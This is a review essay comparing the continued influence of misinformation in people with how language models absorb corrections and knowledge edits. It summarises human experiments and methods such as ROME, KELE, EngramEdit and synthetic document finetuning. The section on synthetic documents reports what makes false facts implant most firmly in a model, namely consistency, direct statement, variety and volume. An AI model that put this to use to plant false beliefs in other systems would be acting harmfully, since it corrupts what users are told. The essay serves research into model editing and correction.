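A correction can repeat the original claim or mention only the new information. Repetition might make the falsehood more familiar and so more believable, but it might also help readers notice the conflict. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, compared the two approaches while tracking the eye movements of 74 students.

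Each student read 12 pairs of short news articles. In one pair, the first article said that someone had deliberately lit a bushfire. The second article had three versions. One said nothing about the cause, another attributed the fire to lightning, and the third reminded readers of the arson report and said that authorities had ruled it out before attributing the fire to lightning. Students then rated statements, such as that the government should spend more on preventing arson. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and a higher inference score means more reliance on the original claim.

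| Second article | Inference score | Named the original cause | Named the new cause | Mentioned that the account had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | 0.73 | n/a | n/a |
| New cause | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| New cause with a reminder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The reminder made students more likely to name the original cause, arson, but less likely to rely on it. Counting every mention of arson would therefore have made the reminder look counterproductive. Students also read the second article slightly faster with the reminder (219 words per minute instead of 210), which Wong and colleagues take as a sign that it helped students connect the two accounts. Better readers benefited more from corrections in general.

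The version with the reminder did better by only 0.06, and the reminder may not have been the cause. In the version without it, students weren't told that arson had been ruled out and had to infer this from the mention of lightning. A fairer comparison would include an explicit denial in both versions. The experiment also had no group that never read about arson. Plenty of people would support spending on arson prevention without reading either article, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining 0.49 came from the false claim.

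### Warning people in advance

*Vaccination against misinformation* (Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues, 2022) tested a more elaborate warning, based on the idea that practice with a weak falsehood prepares people for stronger ones. Before reading the main stories, about half of the 137 participants read a warning and a practice story about a supposedly harmful food additive that researchers had found to be safe. They rated whether the additive should be banned, received feedback on how much the story had misled them, and read about how misinformation works.

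In one of the main stories, a footballer was accused of doping, and the denial came from the director of an anti-doping committee, the player's manager, or a popular sports commentator. The manager would know the truth but has a reason to lie, while the commentator has no reason to lie but also no inside knowledge. Other stories had no correction or never included the false claim.

Without the training, all three kinds of correction reduced reliance on the claim, but none reduced it to the level seen in stories without the claim. With the training, reliance after corrections from sources like the director no longer differed significantly from that level. The training had a small effect on corrections from sources like the commentator and no detectable effect on those from sources like the manager.

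Some of the improvement may come from general caution, because the training also reduced answers that matched the critical claim when people had never read it, though by less than it did for the director's kind of correction. Warnings are also hard to use outside a laboratory, since nobody knows in advance which falsehood people will encounter. Buczel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which combining a warning with an alternative cause worked better than either alone but did not remove the effect.

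This study also measured whether people believed the correction, which the original fire experiments did not. Without the training, people believed the accusation more than a denial from someone like the manager or the commentator, and about as much as one from someone like the director. The more they believed the false claims, the more often they used them in their answers (a correlation of 0.54). So some of what looks like failure to update is people judging the correction less credible than the claim rather than forgetting it, for example when a manager denies that his own player took drugs.

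### Explaining the original mistake

If doubt is part of the problem, explaining how the falsehood arose might help. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022), 365 people read the fire story as a series of social media posts. One group read no correction. The others read a correction with no explanation, one that attributed the falsehood to an honest error, or one that attributed it to a lie.

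People who read no correction referred to the paint and cylinders about three times as often as people who read any of the three corrections. The correction that blamed an error drew an estimated 11 percent fewer references than the plain correction, but the 95 percent interval ran from 44 percent fewer to 32 percent more. For the correction that blamed a lie, the estimated difference was close to zero. The experiment found no benefit from adding an explanation, though it could have missed a moderate one.

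In a second experiment, Connor Desai and Reimers compared the fire with a story about a van crash, in which an early report falsely suggested that the driver had been drinking. Explanations again made no detectable difference, but results differed greatly between the two stories. Between 50 and 81 percent of people who read a correction to the fire story acknowledged it but still referred to the false claim at least once, compared with 18 to 25 percent for the van crash. Each group had only about 20 people, so these percentages are rough. Still, the gap suggests that results from the warehouse fire alone may be a poor guide to other corrections.

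The lack of benefit fits Johnson and Seifert's account of why a replacement cause works. Learning that a witness lied explains why someone reported gas cylinders, but not what caused the explosions.

### What varies across many studies

In their meta-analysis, Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, agreed with the audience's worldview, and came from the source of the original falsehood. They worked less well when the falsehood came from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times, or when time had passed before the correction.

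These studies differed in many other ways, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than an experiment that changes one feature at a time. Repetition does have some experimental support. Buczel and colleagues describe earlier work in which repeating a retraction helped only when people had read the falsehood several times.

The 2017 meta-analysis by Chan, Jones and colleagues found that detailed corrections went with a larger correction effect but also with more persistence of the falsehood. Both can be larger when the original falsehood is more convincing. Suppose that one false story raises belief by 40 points and a correction removes 30, while another raises it by 20 and a correction removes 15. Each correction removes three quarters of the increase, but the more convincing story shows both more correction (30 points against 15) and more persistence (10 against 5). If researchers tended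 to write detailed corrections for more convincing stories, detail would be correlated with both even if it did no harm. The detail could also do some harm, for example by repeating the false claim, and the correlation doesn't show which explanation is right.

### What makes synthetic documents work

Synthetic document finetuning changed what a model treats as true more deeply than the other methods Slocum and colleagues tested. Their appendix reports experiments that altered one part of the method at a time. The new facts were false, so the results show what helps a model accept a claim that contradicts what it already knows.

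One experiment started with deliberately poor documents, which contradicted the imagined world in places, supported the false claim only vaguely and had obvious placeholders instead of names. A language model then revised the documents to improve one feature at a time. Making them consistent with the imagined world, or having them state the claim more directly, substantially strengthened the trained model's acceptance of the claim. Making them more realistic mattered much less.

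Slocum and colleagues found that the documents' apparent authority made no difference, whether they attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. Replacing technical terms with everyday language lowered some scores, especially on a test that showed the model detailed technical descriptions of the true and false accounts. But it also made the documents more generic, so it's unclear which change lowered the scores.

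One experiment varied the number of different prompts used to generate the documents while keeping the total at 40,000. In the least varied set, every document was a paraphrase of one description. Variety mattered mainly for downstream questions, so repetition alone is not enough. Giving AlphaEdit many more rewordings of each fact brought no consistent improvement.

Models usually began to accept a false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens, depending on the claim. For the more plausible claims, repeating a small set of documents worked about as well as using 40,000 different ones. For one egregious claim, cutting the set to 2,000 different documents without changing the total amount of training lowered the share of answers consistent with the claim from 80 to 50 percent.

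The probability the model had assigned to the false account beforehand explained nearly 60 percent of the differences between facts on most tests. This should help true corrections, which usually agree with the rest of what a model has learned, but it could hinder them when the falsehood is more plausible than the truth, as with the surprising news events in the same study.

### Practice at using the new fact

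Varied documents include some of a fact's consequences, but a model can also practice drawing them. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, did this in four steps:

1. Another model, Gemini 3, writes a short background story that explains the new fact, such as Robert Sterling becoming chief executive of McDonald's.
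2. The model to be edited suggests related facts that it already knows and turns them into questions that require the new one. One asks for the slogan of the company Sterling leads.
3. A copy of the model, called the teacher, answers these questions with the story in its prompt.
4. The edited model, called the student, learns to give the same answers, mostly without seeing the story.

The training reduces

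D_KL(p_θ(r | c, q) ‖ p_θ′(r | q))

where q is the question, c the story and r a response. The first term gives the teacher's probabilities for each response and the second gives the student's. The quantity D_KL measures how far apart they are and is zero when they match.

The most informative comparison is with a second student that also learned from a teacher with a story but practiced only on rewordings of the direct question. The table shows the percentage of multi-hop questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly after false edits from MQuAKE.

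| Training | Answering immediately | Writing out its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Direct questions, final answers only | 36.0 | 41.8 |
| Multi-hop questions, final answers only | 89.0 | 43.6 |
| Direct questions, with the teacher's reasoning | not tested | 60.8 |
| Multi-hop questions, with the teacher's reasoning | not tested | 83.0 |

Practice on the consequences of new facts raised the model's score from 36 to 89 percent when it answered immediately. Almost all of that gain disappeared when the model wrote out its reasoning, unless it had also learned from the teacher's reasoning. In one answer, it recalled the newly taught claim that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, then called it fictional and went back to what it had known before. The claim was in fact false, as in earlier edits of this kind.

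Realistic updates about invented people gave a different result. The student scored 88.7 percent on multi-hop questions after practicing only on direct questions, with a background story behind the teacher's answers. Multi-hop practice raised this only to 93.8 percent. When the student wrote out its reasoning on questions that needed two or three new facts, training on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers lowered the score from 99.0 to 58.3 percent. Gao and colleagues found that the student sometimes repeated irrelevant steps from the teacher's reasoning. Practice on consequences therefore seems to help most when the new fact is implausible.

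The background story helped in every comparison. When given only a statement of the new fact, the teacher sometimes wrote that it had to go along with the user's claim even though the claim conflicted with reality. The student then learned to treat the fact as a temporary assumption.

The researchers also reworded the test questions so that the model couldn't rely on familiar phrasing, and the scores barely changed. But a reworded question may still use a connection the model practiced, so this result doesn't show how well the model would handle consequences nobody had anticipated. The edited models also sometimes applied new facts where they didn't belong.

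*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes CoT2Edit, a method that trains a model once to reason from whatever new facts it receives, instead of training it on each fact. A retrieval system then supplies the relevant fact for each question. On one set of edits, Llama 3 gave the new fact 55 percent of the time with retrieval alone and 94 percent after the training. On reworded questions, its score rose from 51 to 90 percent.

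CoT2Edit also scored 92 percent on related questions from MQuAKE, compared with 74 percent for AlphaEdit. But its training data included 2,000 entries from MQuAKE, so the model had already been trained on questions of that kind. The method also leaves the old fact in the weights, and if retrieval misses the new fact, nothing else corrects the model.

### Erasing the old fact first

If old answers return because an edit leaves the old fact in place, weakening that fact should help. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, tested this on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They first measured how much of the old fact remained after an edit with what they called the Retain Score:

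RS = (D_old − μ) / σ

D_old is the raw score, or logit, that the model gives the old answer as its next word. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for all possible words. If the old answer, "Paris", scores 12 after an edit, and the mean and standard deviation are both 2, the Retain Score is (12 − 2) / 2 = 5. "Paris" is then still five standard deviations above the mean, even if the new answer, "London", scores higher.

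After ROME edits, questions with higher Retain Scores got more old answers and fewer correct ones. A question's score is the sum of the scores for all its edited facts, so questions with more edits tend to score higher and may also be harder. The added difficulty could explain the drop in correct answers, but not easily the rise in old ones.

The KELE method changes the search that ROME uses to find the new value. It adds a penalty whenever the old answer scores above the model's k-th most likely word, so the search has to lower the old answer's score while raising the new one's. The table gives average results for GPT-J on MQuAKE, in percent.

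| Method | Correct new answers | Old answers |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 5.5 | 35.2 |
| ROME | 14.6 | 18.4 |
| KELE | 24.0 | 13.0 |

Old answers fell by about five points and correct answers rose by more than nine, so the benefit went beyond replacing old answers with new ones. Some of the benefit may have come from the choice of layer. Zhang and colleagues edited layer 12 of GPT-J for these questions but left ROME at its standard layer, and He and colleagues later showed that changing the edit's depth alone changes multi-hop scores. Stronger erasure made old answers rarer, which supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation, but beyond the mildest setting it did not increase correct answers further, perhaps because it damaged other knowledge. The improvement was also much smaller in GPT-2 XL, where correct answers rose from 10.3 to 12.0 percent.

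### Keeping facts in a separate memory

Some newer models store part of their knowledge outside the main network, which makes facts easier to change. In DeepSeek's Engram design, the model looks up a stored list of numbers, called an embedding, for each short sequence of words it processes. Switching this memory off severely reduces the model's factual knowledge but mostly preserves its ability to reason about text in the prompt.

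Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, published in October, edit only these embeddings. They first write several versions of the statement to be changed and find what the memory would have to supply for the model to give the new answer. Then they spread that change over the embeddings that the statements use, by minimizing

‖AU − B‖² + Σ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

The matrix A records which statements use which embeddings, and B contains the changes the statements need. Each row uⱼ of U is the change to one embedding, and λⱼ is the penalty for changing it. Common word sequences get larger penalties because they appear in many unrelated sentences.

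For example, suppose a statement needs a total change of 1 and uses the embeddings for "of France", with a penalty of 1, and "capital of France", with a penalty of 0.1. The best solution changes the first by about 0.08 and the second by about 0.83. The embedding for the rarer phrase, "capital of France", changes ten times as much, so other sentences about France change little.

On CounterFact, the edited model gave the new fact for 99.5 percent of the original prompts and 97.0 percent of reworded ones. The best competing method reached 67.1 percent on the reworded prompts. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 86.8 percent before editing to 85.2 percent after. On MQuAKE, Cai and colleagues report nearly three times the accuracy of the best competing method when the model wrote out its reasoning.

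Written reasoning probably matters here because an edited embedding has an effect only when its phrase appears in the text. The question "What is the capital of the country where the Louvre is located?" doesn't contain the phrase "capital of France", so an edit to that phrase's embedding can't affect the first word of the answer. If the model writes "The Louvre is in France, and the capital of France is", the phrase appears and the model looks up the edited embedding. That would avoid a problem seen in GPT-J, where the model identified the connecting country only after the edited layers had run. However, the edit doesn't change any copy of the old fact in the main network, and such a copy could still affect answers when the phrase never appears.

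### Whether corrections survive

Most of the experiments on people tested them soon after the correction. The study by Connor Desai and Reimers took about 16 minutes and the one by Buczel and colleagues about 30. The meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were weaker when they came after a delay, but this doesn't show whether a successful correction fades over the following weeks.

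For models, further training or editing is the closest equivalent to the passage of time. Gao and colleagues divided their edits into five batches and trained the model on them one at a time. Its performance on earlier batches declined gradually and modestly, on both direct and multi-hop questions.

Methods that keep rewriting the same weights can decline much faster than methods that store edits outside the model. Fu and colleagues edited Llama 3's attitudes toward various topics and measured how often the edits still worked as their number grew from 1,000 to 10,000. The success rate fell from 76 to 53 percent for AlphaEdit, which rewrites the weights, and from 87 to 85 percent for CoT2Edit, which stores its edits externally.

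Another way to test a correction is to train the model afterward for an unrelated purpose. The corrected capitals in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments survived such training, but only in single runs and on direct prompts. Jose and Stastny showed that an association can pass many tests and still give way to an older one during later training. A more complete test would be to correct a falsehood the model had learned, train the model for an ordinary task, and then ask it both direct questions and questions whose answers depend on the corrected fact.

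### Factors tested in people and in models

The table compares the evidence for each factor. Some of the tests are only loosely equivalent, because the experiments on models mostly replaced true facts with false ones.

| Factor | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A replacement for the old claim | Another cause reduced reliance on the old one | Telling a model it was wrong rarely produced a right answer unless the user supplied one |
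| Consistency | Coherent corrections worked better | Consistent documents implanted facts more firmly |
| Repetition | Repeated falsehoods were harder to correct | More documents helped, especially for implausible facts |
| Credibility of the source | Affected belief in the correction | Made no difference in synthetic documents |
| A warning | Helped when the correction was credible | A general instruction to correct errors in the prompt had mixed results |
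| A reminder of the old claim | Helped slightly, but came with an explicit denial | No direct test |
| An explanation of the original mistake | No detectable benefit | No direct test |
| Delay before the correction | Went with weaker corrections | No direct test |
| Practice on consequences | No direct test | Large benefit for implausible facts |
| Erasing the old fact | No direct test | Reduced old answers in two older models |
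| A separate store of facts | Not applicable | Improved use of new facts |

The findings on people and models differ most clearly on credibility. People consider who is speaking, at least when a warning prompts them to, but the names in synthetic documents had no measurable effect on what a model learned from them. However, readers had to choose between a claim and a denial from identifiable sources, while the model's training documents all supported the same claim. A closer test would train a model on conflicting documents and vary which side had the better sources.

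### A replacement cause and training on consequences

A replacement cause and training on consequences seem similar because both connect the new information to other facts. In the fire story, arson explains the explosions and gives readers an answer when an experimenter asks about them. In the study by Gao and colleagues, multi-hop questions connect a new chief executive to the company's slogan.

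But the arson message and training on consequences supply different things. After a plain retraction, readers know that the closet was empty but not what caused the fire. The arson message gives them a cause, and they can work out the rest without practice because they already know that gasoline burns and that an arsonist deserves punishment. A knowledge edit leaves no such gap, because it provides a new object, such as London in place of Paris, but the edited model often can't use it. Training on consequences gives the model practice in connecting the new fact to what follows from it.

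The teacher in this method resembles a human reader more than the student does. It has the background story in its prompt and can answer questions about the consequences without extra training. The student needs training because it has to answer without the story. Some of the apparent difference between people and models may therefore come from comparing a person who has just read a story with a model that has to recall a fact from its weights.

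The background story is closer to a replacement cause than the practice questions are, because it explains how the new situation came about. But it also makes the new fact more believable, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Researchers could adapt Johnson and Seifert's design to separate them. They would train a model on a false cause for an invented event, then correct one copy with a bare denial and another with a denial and a new cause, using equally believable documents for both. If adding the new cause was enough to reduce answers based on the old one, the parallel with people would be much stronger. If the model still needed practice on the consequences, that would mean it had trouble using the correction, which a replacement cause would not fix on its own.

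## How far the comparison between people and models holds

Psychologists disagree about why people keep using a claim after a retraction. They may revise their understanding of the event only in part, or fail to recall the retraction when they need it. They may also keep the claim deliberately because it explains so much, or because they have good reason to think it is true. A language model could share only some of these causes.

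### A picture of the event that readers only partly revise

People reading a news story form a mental picture of the event from what the story states and what they infer. Psychologists call this picture a situation model, and it is the "model" in the model-updating account. According to that account, readers only partly revise the picture after a retraction, because removing the gas cylinders from it would leave the explosions unexplained. They then use the partly revised picture to answer later questions.

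Most of the evidence for this account had been indirect. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tried to measure the picture directly. They gave 435 people in Britain a story about a waterworks that stopped taking water from a river full of dead fish. One reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste, and another later said there was no evidence against the company. Each reporter was either a journalist who had been right in the past or a blogger who had been wrong. Half of the participants learned this just before reading each reporter's statement, and the other half learned it afterwards.

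Right after each statement, participants answered nine questions about the situation, such as how risky the water would be to drink. Their answers show how much the accusation affected their understanding of the event. After 45 minutes of other tasks, they rated six claims, including one that the company should take responsibility.

Credibility affected only the judgments of people who knew about it beforehand. They agreed more with the accusation at the end if the accuser was credible, and less if the person retracting it was credible. People who learned about the reporters afterwards showed neither effect, although they had the information long before the final test. Hey and colleagues conclude that credibility works by shaping people's impressions as they form them.

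They also estimated how much of the effect ran through the answers to the nine questions. For the accuser's credibility, the standardized effect on final agreement was 0.35, and all but 0.07 of it ran through those answers. For the credibility of the retraction, the effect was −0.32, but only −0.08 ran through them. The answers therefore left about three quarters of the retraction effect unexplained, which is a problem for a theory about how people respond to retractions.

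Two other results lack a clear explanation. Among people who knew the reporters' credibility beforehand, answers given before the retraction predicted final judgments about as well as answers given after it. The retraction may therefore have added a second version of events without replacing the first. Among people who learned about credibility late, answers given before the retraction predicted neither the answers given after it nor the final judgments.

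Another weakness is that the nine questions and the final statements all reflect agreement with the accusation, so someone who distrusts drug companies would score high on both. Every group in the experiment also read the accusation, so the results show what changes people's agreement after a retraction, but not how much of that agreement came from the false claim.

If something similar happens in a language model, an old value in the prompt should still affect what the model computes after the correction. Ding tested this with statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday", followed by a correction to Monday. The control prompt said that a dinner was on Thursday, so it contained the same word without the false claim. In eight of nine models, the odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" were about 1.8 to 10 times as high with the false claim as with the control.

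In six models, the false statement still affected the answer when Ding stopped the answer from drawing on it directly, but not when Ding stopped all later words from drawing on it. The old value therefore reached the answer through later words, including those in the correction itself.

That looks more like incomplete updating than a failure to find the correction. Psychologists propose that people keep relying on a falsehood because removing it would leave a gap in their understanding of events. But that can't be why the model keeps the old value, because a meeting on Thursday explains nothing else in the prompt. The account fits an edit of the weights even less, because the model reads no story during the edit and forms no picture of events to revise.

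### Remembering the claim without the retraction

On the retrieval-failure account, people store both the claim and the retraction. The claim comes to mind automatically, but recalling the retraction takes effort and sometimes fails. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes this as a competition between memories. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* adds that people can find a claim familiar without remembering where they encountered it or whether it was true. Repetition makes the claim more familiar, which would explain why repeated falsehoods are harder to correct. *Exploring Memory Mechanisms Underlying the Continued Influence Effect* reports simulations showing that memory processes could produce the effect, though these don't establish that they do so in people.

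Hey and colleagues argue that their experiment counts against a pure retrieval account. People who learned late that the accuser was an unreliable blogger could still have used this information when they recalled the accusation, but it made no difference. However, they may have forgotten it during the 45-minute delay. The researchers checked that people found the journalists more credible than the bloggers, but they showed the descriptions again for this check, so it didn't test what people remembered. Hey and colleagues consider forgetting unlikely but don't rule it out.

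The eye-movement study by Wong and colleagues is evidence against the simplest explanation, that familiarity alone drives the effect. Reminding people of the original claim should have made it more familiar, but they relied on it less. The reminder also improved their memory of the retraction, so the result still fits an explanation in which people rely on the claim because they fail to recall the retraction.

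A retraction that is still in the prompt remains available to a language model, but the model may fail to use it. When Ding prevented the answer from drawing on the correcting sentence, the old value's influence grew in all nine models. Access to the correction therefore matters, as the retrieval account predicts, even though the old value also persists by another route. *Lost with a Map* (2026) found that the original statement of an old value still had a measurable effect several turns after the conversation updated that value. This result fits either account, because an old statement could affect the answer directly or through the text that follows it.

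If the account is right, a cue to the old fact should bring it back in a model whose weights were edited. Old answers return when a prompt contains them, but the model may just be copying from the prompt. A test could check for this by putting an unrelated third name in the prompt and seeing whether the model repeats it too.

### Keeping a claim because it explains something

*To be continued*, a preprint covering six experiments with 1,446 people, found that people commonly use a retracted claim while knowing that it is misleading. Those who did so relied on the claim more than other participants did, and said they used it because it was relevant and explained what had happened. Memory failure can't explain their behavior, since they had the retraction in mind.

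The preprint proposes that people weigh the effort of building a new explanation against the uncertainty of having none. They can therefore keep relying on a false claim that ties the whole story together if the retraction offers no replacement. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) makes a related point, noting that studies of how people judge a person's character have found the effect only some of the time. Those studies often list unrelated actions, so a retracted accusation may have little else to support it, whereas in a story about a fire, several other details fit the false claim.

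People's stated reasons may be after-the-fact justifications. The task could also produce some of the effect, because people asked what caused the explosions may give the best available answer even if they don't believe it. After a debriefing, reliance on the claim fell most among people who had identified it as misleading, which suggests that many of them could drop it easily once they had a reason to.

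A test on a language model would measure whether the model returns to a withdrawn cause more often when the prompt gives no other explanation for the event. The test wouldn't need to assume that the model wants anything. Most knowledge edits can't be used for this test because they supply a replacement for the withdrawn claim.

### When it is reasonable to keep believing

Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, question whether it is a mistake to still be influenced by a claim after it has been retracted. They treat the claim and the retraction as conflicting testimony, so a reader who can't be sure which is right should not accept the retraction simply because it came later.

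Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each message should change a belief:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable a message is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the closet held paint. Suppose also that, if there was paint, the report is four times as likely as if there wasn't, and the retraction is half as likely.

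| Stage | Likelihood ratio | Odds of paint | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | none | 1 to 4 | 0.20 |
| After the report | 4 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| After the retraction | 1/2 | 1 to 2 | 0.33 |

This reader remembers everything and makes no errors, but still ends up more suspicious of paint than someone who never read about it. Only a retraction as strong as the report, with a ratio of 1/4, would bring the probability back to 0.20.

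The same arithmetic seems to predict that people who read only the retraction should think paint in the closet less likely than they did at the start. Their odds would be 1/4 × 1/2, or 1 to 8, a probability of 0.11. Connor Desai and Reimers found no clear difference between these readers and those who had read the claim first. But the retraction in their study said that the closet "reportedly" contained paint, so both groups learned that a report existed. If both groups gave that report the same weight, both should end at 0.33.

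Whether people actually reason this way is less certain. Madsen, Desai and Pilditch (2019), in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, asked 101 people how likely reliable and unreliable sources were to make mistaken statements. They also asked how a second report would depend on the first, since someone who retracts a claim usually knows what the first source said. From the average answers, they calculated that people with these assumptions should still believe the claim more after the retraction than they did at the start, but trust the sources less.

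Trust did fall, and people's agreement with follow-up statements showed continued influence. But when people estimated the claim's probability directly, they put it below the starting level, which was lower than their own assumptions justified. This comparison is hard to interpret because the researchers calculated the starting level from the control group's answers, and the paper describes that group inconsistently, first as people who never read the claim and later as people who read it without a retraction. Desai and colleagues later reported that many participants accepted the assumptions that make continued influence rational, but very few could carry out the full calculation. The theory therefore gives a good reason not to call every case of continued influence irrational, but weaker evidence about how readers actually reason.

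People don't always keep relying on a falsehood after it is corrected. Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025), in *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, gave 200 Americans a story in which one prosecutor accused a politician of taking a bribe and another denied it. The accusation raised belief in the bribe by 7 to 9 points out of 100. After the denial, belief returned to within about 3 points of where it began, whether or not the politician belonged to the reader's party. The averages were close to the Bayesian predictions.

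The accusation had so little initial effect that there was not much to persist. If a third of that effect had survived, as the 2017 meta-analysis suggests for stronger claims, the difference would have been under 3 points, which the study could easily have missed. Sanna and colleagues also asked only about the bribe itself. Madsen and colleagues had earlier found continued influence in follow-up questions but not in direct estimates, so a direct question may not reveal it.

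The Bayesian account could apply to a language model that reads conflicting reports in a prompt. An experimenter could ask the model to rate how reliable each source is, calculate what it should conclude given those ratings, and compare this with its answers. A model that still gave some weight to the gas cylinders might be handling the evidence correctly.

### An edit is not a message

A reader can weigh a retraction against the original report, but a model can't weigh an edit this way. ROME calculates whatever change makes "London" the likely answer, without giving the model any information about who says the capital has changed or what evidence they have. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) include this missing context among the 12 open problems they list in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. They argue that people use a new claim's source and the conversation around it to interpret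 the claim.

The lack of a source may matter less than it seems. In the waterworks experiment, people who knew nothing yet about the accuser's record agreed with the accusation about as much as people who knew the accuser was reliable. They seem to have assumed that an unknown accuser was credible.

A more serious difference is that a language model may never have learned how to revise what it holds to be true. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a fixed body of text. Later training encourages truthful answers, but it also uses a fixed set of examples. Hase and colleagues point out that neither process requires the model to take in a change and work out its consequences. A few steps of training on "The capital of France is London" may therefore not lead to anything like the revision a person would attempt. They also mention some contrary evidence that models sometimes learn more from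 data that have proved informative in earlier training.

It is hard to tell why a model fails after an edit. The editing method may be crude, or the model may be poor at keeping its answers consistent regardless of the method. Hase and colleagues add a third possibility, that a model trained on text by many authors imitates different authors in different contexts and has no single set of beliefs to edit. Models do much better when new facts are put in the prompt, which suggests that editing methods cause a large part of the problem. If so, a low score on a downstream question reflects the method more than how the model responds to correction.

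Further training on varied documents is closer to what happens to a reader, because the documents contain reasons and sources. But the researchers still choose how often each claim appears, and the model cannot decide that the documents are unreliable and stop reading.

### One sentence against many texts

Readers of the fire story learn about the paint from a single message and read the retraction seven messages later. A model learns that Paris is the capital of France from a vast number of texts, so the same amount of resistance to correction would mean very different things in the two cases.

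Hase and colleagues use a simple rule to calculate how much evidence should count. In an invented world that they built for their tests, the probability that a person attended a certain university is

(1 + sentences naming that university) / (number of possible universities + all sentences about where the person studied)

Suppose there are ten possible universities, and nine sentences name the first and one names the second. The probability of the second is (1 + 1) / (10 + 10), or 0.10. Adding one more sentence that names the second raises its probability to 3/21, or 0.14. Reaching 0.95 would take 340 such sentences in total. The evidence would therefore justify only a small change in a model's answer after one contrary sentence.

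Most editing benchmarks replace true facts with false ones, so a model edited to name another city as the French capital may be reasoning soundly if it still associates the capital with the Seine.

Hase and colleagues cite earlier work in which inserting false statements into models was easier than correcting the models' own mistakes. High success rates at inserting false statements may therefore exaggerate how well the same methods would fix real errors. Results from Huang and colleagues' benchmark of real errors also suggested this.

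Researchers can remove the imbalance by training a model on a falsehood before correcting it, because they then control how much text supports each side. Tian and Rizoiu did this with capitals, but most of the failures after correction came from damage to the model's ability to answer. That damage has no obvious counterpart in a reader who has just learned that a closet was empty.

### What should follow from an edit

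The main consequence of the retraction in the fire story is clear. If the closet was empty, paint and gas cylinders stored there did not feed the fire. For many edits to language models, however, nobody can say what ought to change.

Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. A benchmark that counts only one of these answers as correct relies on an unstated assumption. The same problem arises when an edit only negates a claim. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new address could be almost anywhere.

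The difficulty grows with the size of the change. If the moon were made of cheese, the solar system would need a different history, and the Apollo missions would have gone differently too; they might have brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Researchers would like to test editing methods on changes this large, but they have no list of right answers for these cases.

Other consequences are a matter of degree. Learning that a newly discovered animal has a backbone should change the estimated chance that it is venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. The right answer also depends on what else the model treats as true, and few benchmarks check more of this than the connecting facts in a question.

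Hase and colleagues built their invented world to get around these problems. They took entities such as people and places from Wikidata and made some facts depend on others, so that where a person studied affected their likely occupation. They trained a small language model, with 83 million weights, on 204 million tokens of text about this world. They then used Bayesian inference to calculate the exact probability of each consequence after an edit.

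The edited model gave the new fact essentially every time, but it got only 1 percent of related questions right when the edit should have changed their answers. In one example, the researchers edited the model's answer about which university Grace Stone Coates had attended. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make the change.

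The test has definite answers, so ambiguity can't explain this failure, but those answers depend on an unusual rule. The Bayesian calculation predicts a person's occupation from where they studied, even if the training text states the occupation directly. In real life, learning that a well-known film producer had attended a different university wouldn't make anyone conclude that she was a politician, so it would be sensible for a model to keep the old occupation, even though that is wrong in the test's invented world. The model was also very small and had not learned what words such as "and" and "not" mean, so larger models might do better.

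Benchmarks differ in how directly the answers to their questions follow from an edit. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, that sibling must have Prince as a sibling. If an edit changes the prime minister, facts already on record determine who the prime minister's spouse is. Failure on questions like these is better evidence that a model can't use an edit than failure on questions such as what language a person would speak after a change of citizenship.

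### What it would mean for a model to remember a retraction

The human effect is striking because it occurs in people who can report the retraction. For an edited model, the usual equivalent of reporting the retraction is giving the new fact, which is a different ability. Someone who remembers the retraction in the fire story knows that a later report contradicted an earlier one. An edited model that answers "London" may be unable to say that the answer was ever Paris or that anyone changed it.

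A closer equivalent would be a model that can state that a claim was withdrawn. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested whether models could do this for scientific articles. The models identified only 12 to 18 percent of high-profile retracted articles, although their training text had probably mentioned the retractions several times. They wrongly described about 0.1 percent of other articles as retracted, so the correct answers were not guesses. The study suggests that models may usually lose the information, or may store it without a link to the article's title and abstract.

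Most of the time, then, these models would not meet the first condition for the human effect. They resemble the many online readers of the fire story who couldn't report the retraction, and if they used a retracted article's findings, the reason might simply be that they failed to identify it as retracted. The study did not examine whether they used those findings. A stronger test would include only articles that a model correctly identifies as retracted, with questions that depend on their conclusions.

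The condition is easy to check when the retraction is in the prompt, because an experimenter can ask the model to repeat it. The coding assistants that acknowledged a user's clarification but did not revise their answers came close to the human pattern in this respect, although their original error was misreading a request, not accepting a false claim.

### What the comparison has contributed

These differences limit how far results on models apply to human memory, and how far results on people apply to models. They matter less for a practical problem the two fields share: a person or a model can state a correction and still give answers that don't fit it. Whatever its cause, this problem justifies using the same basic test design in both fields.

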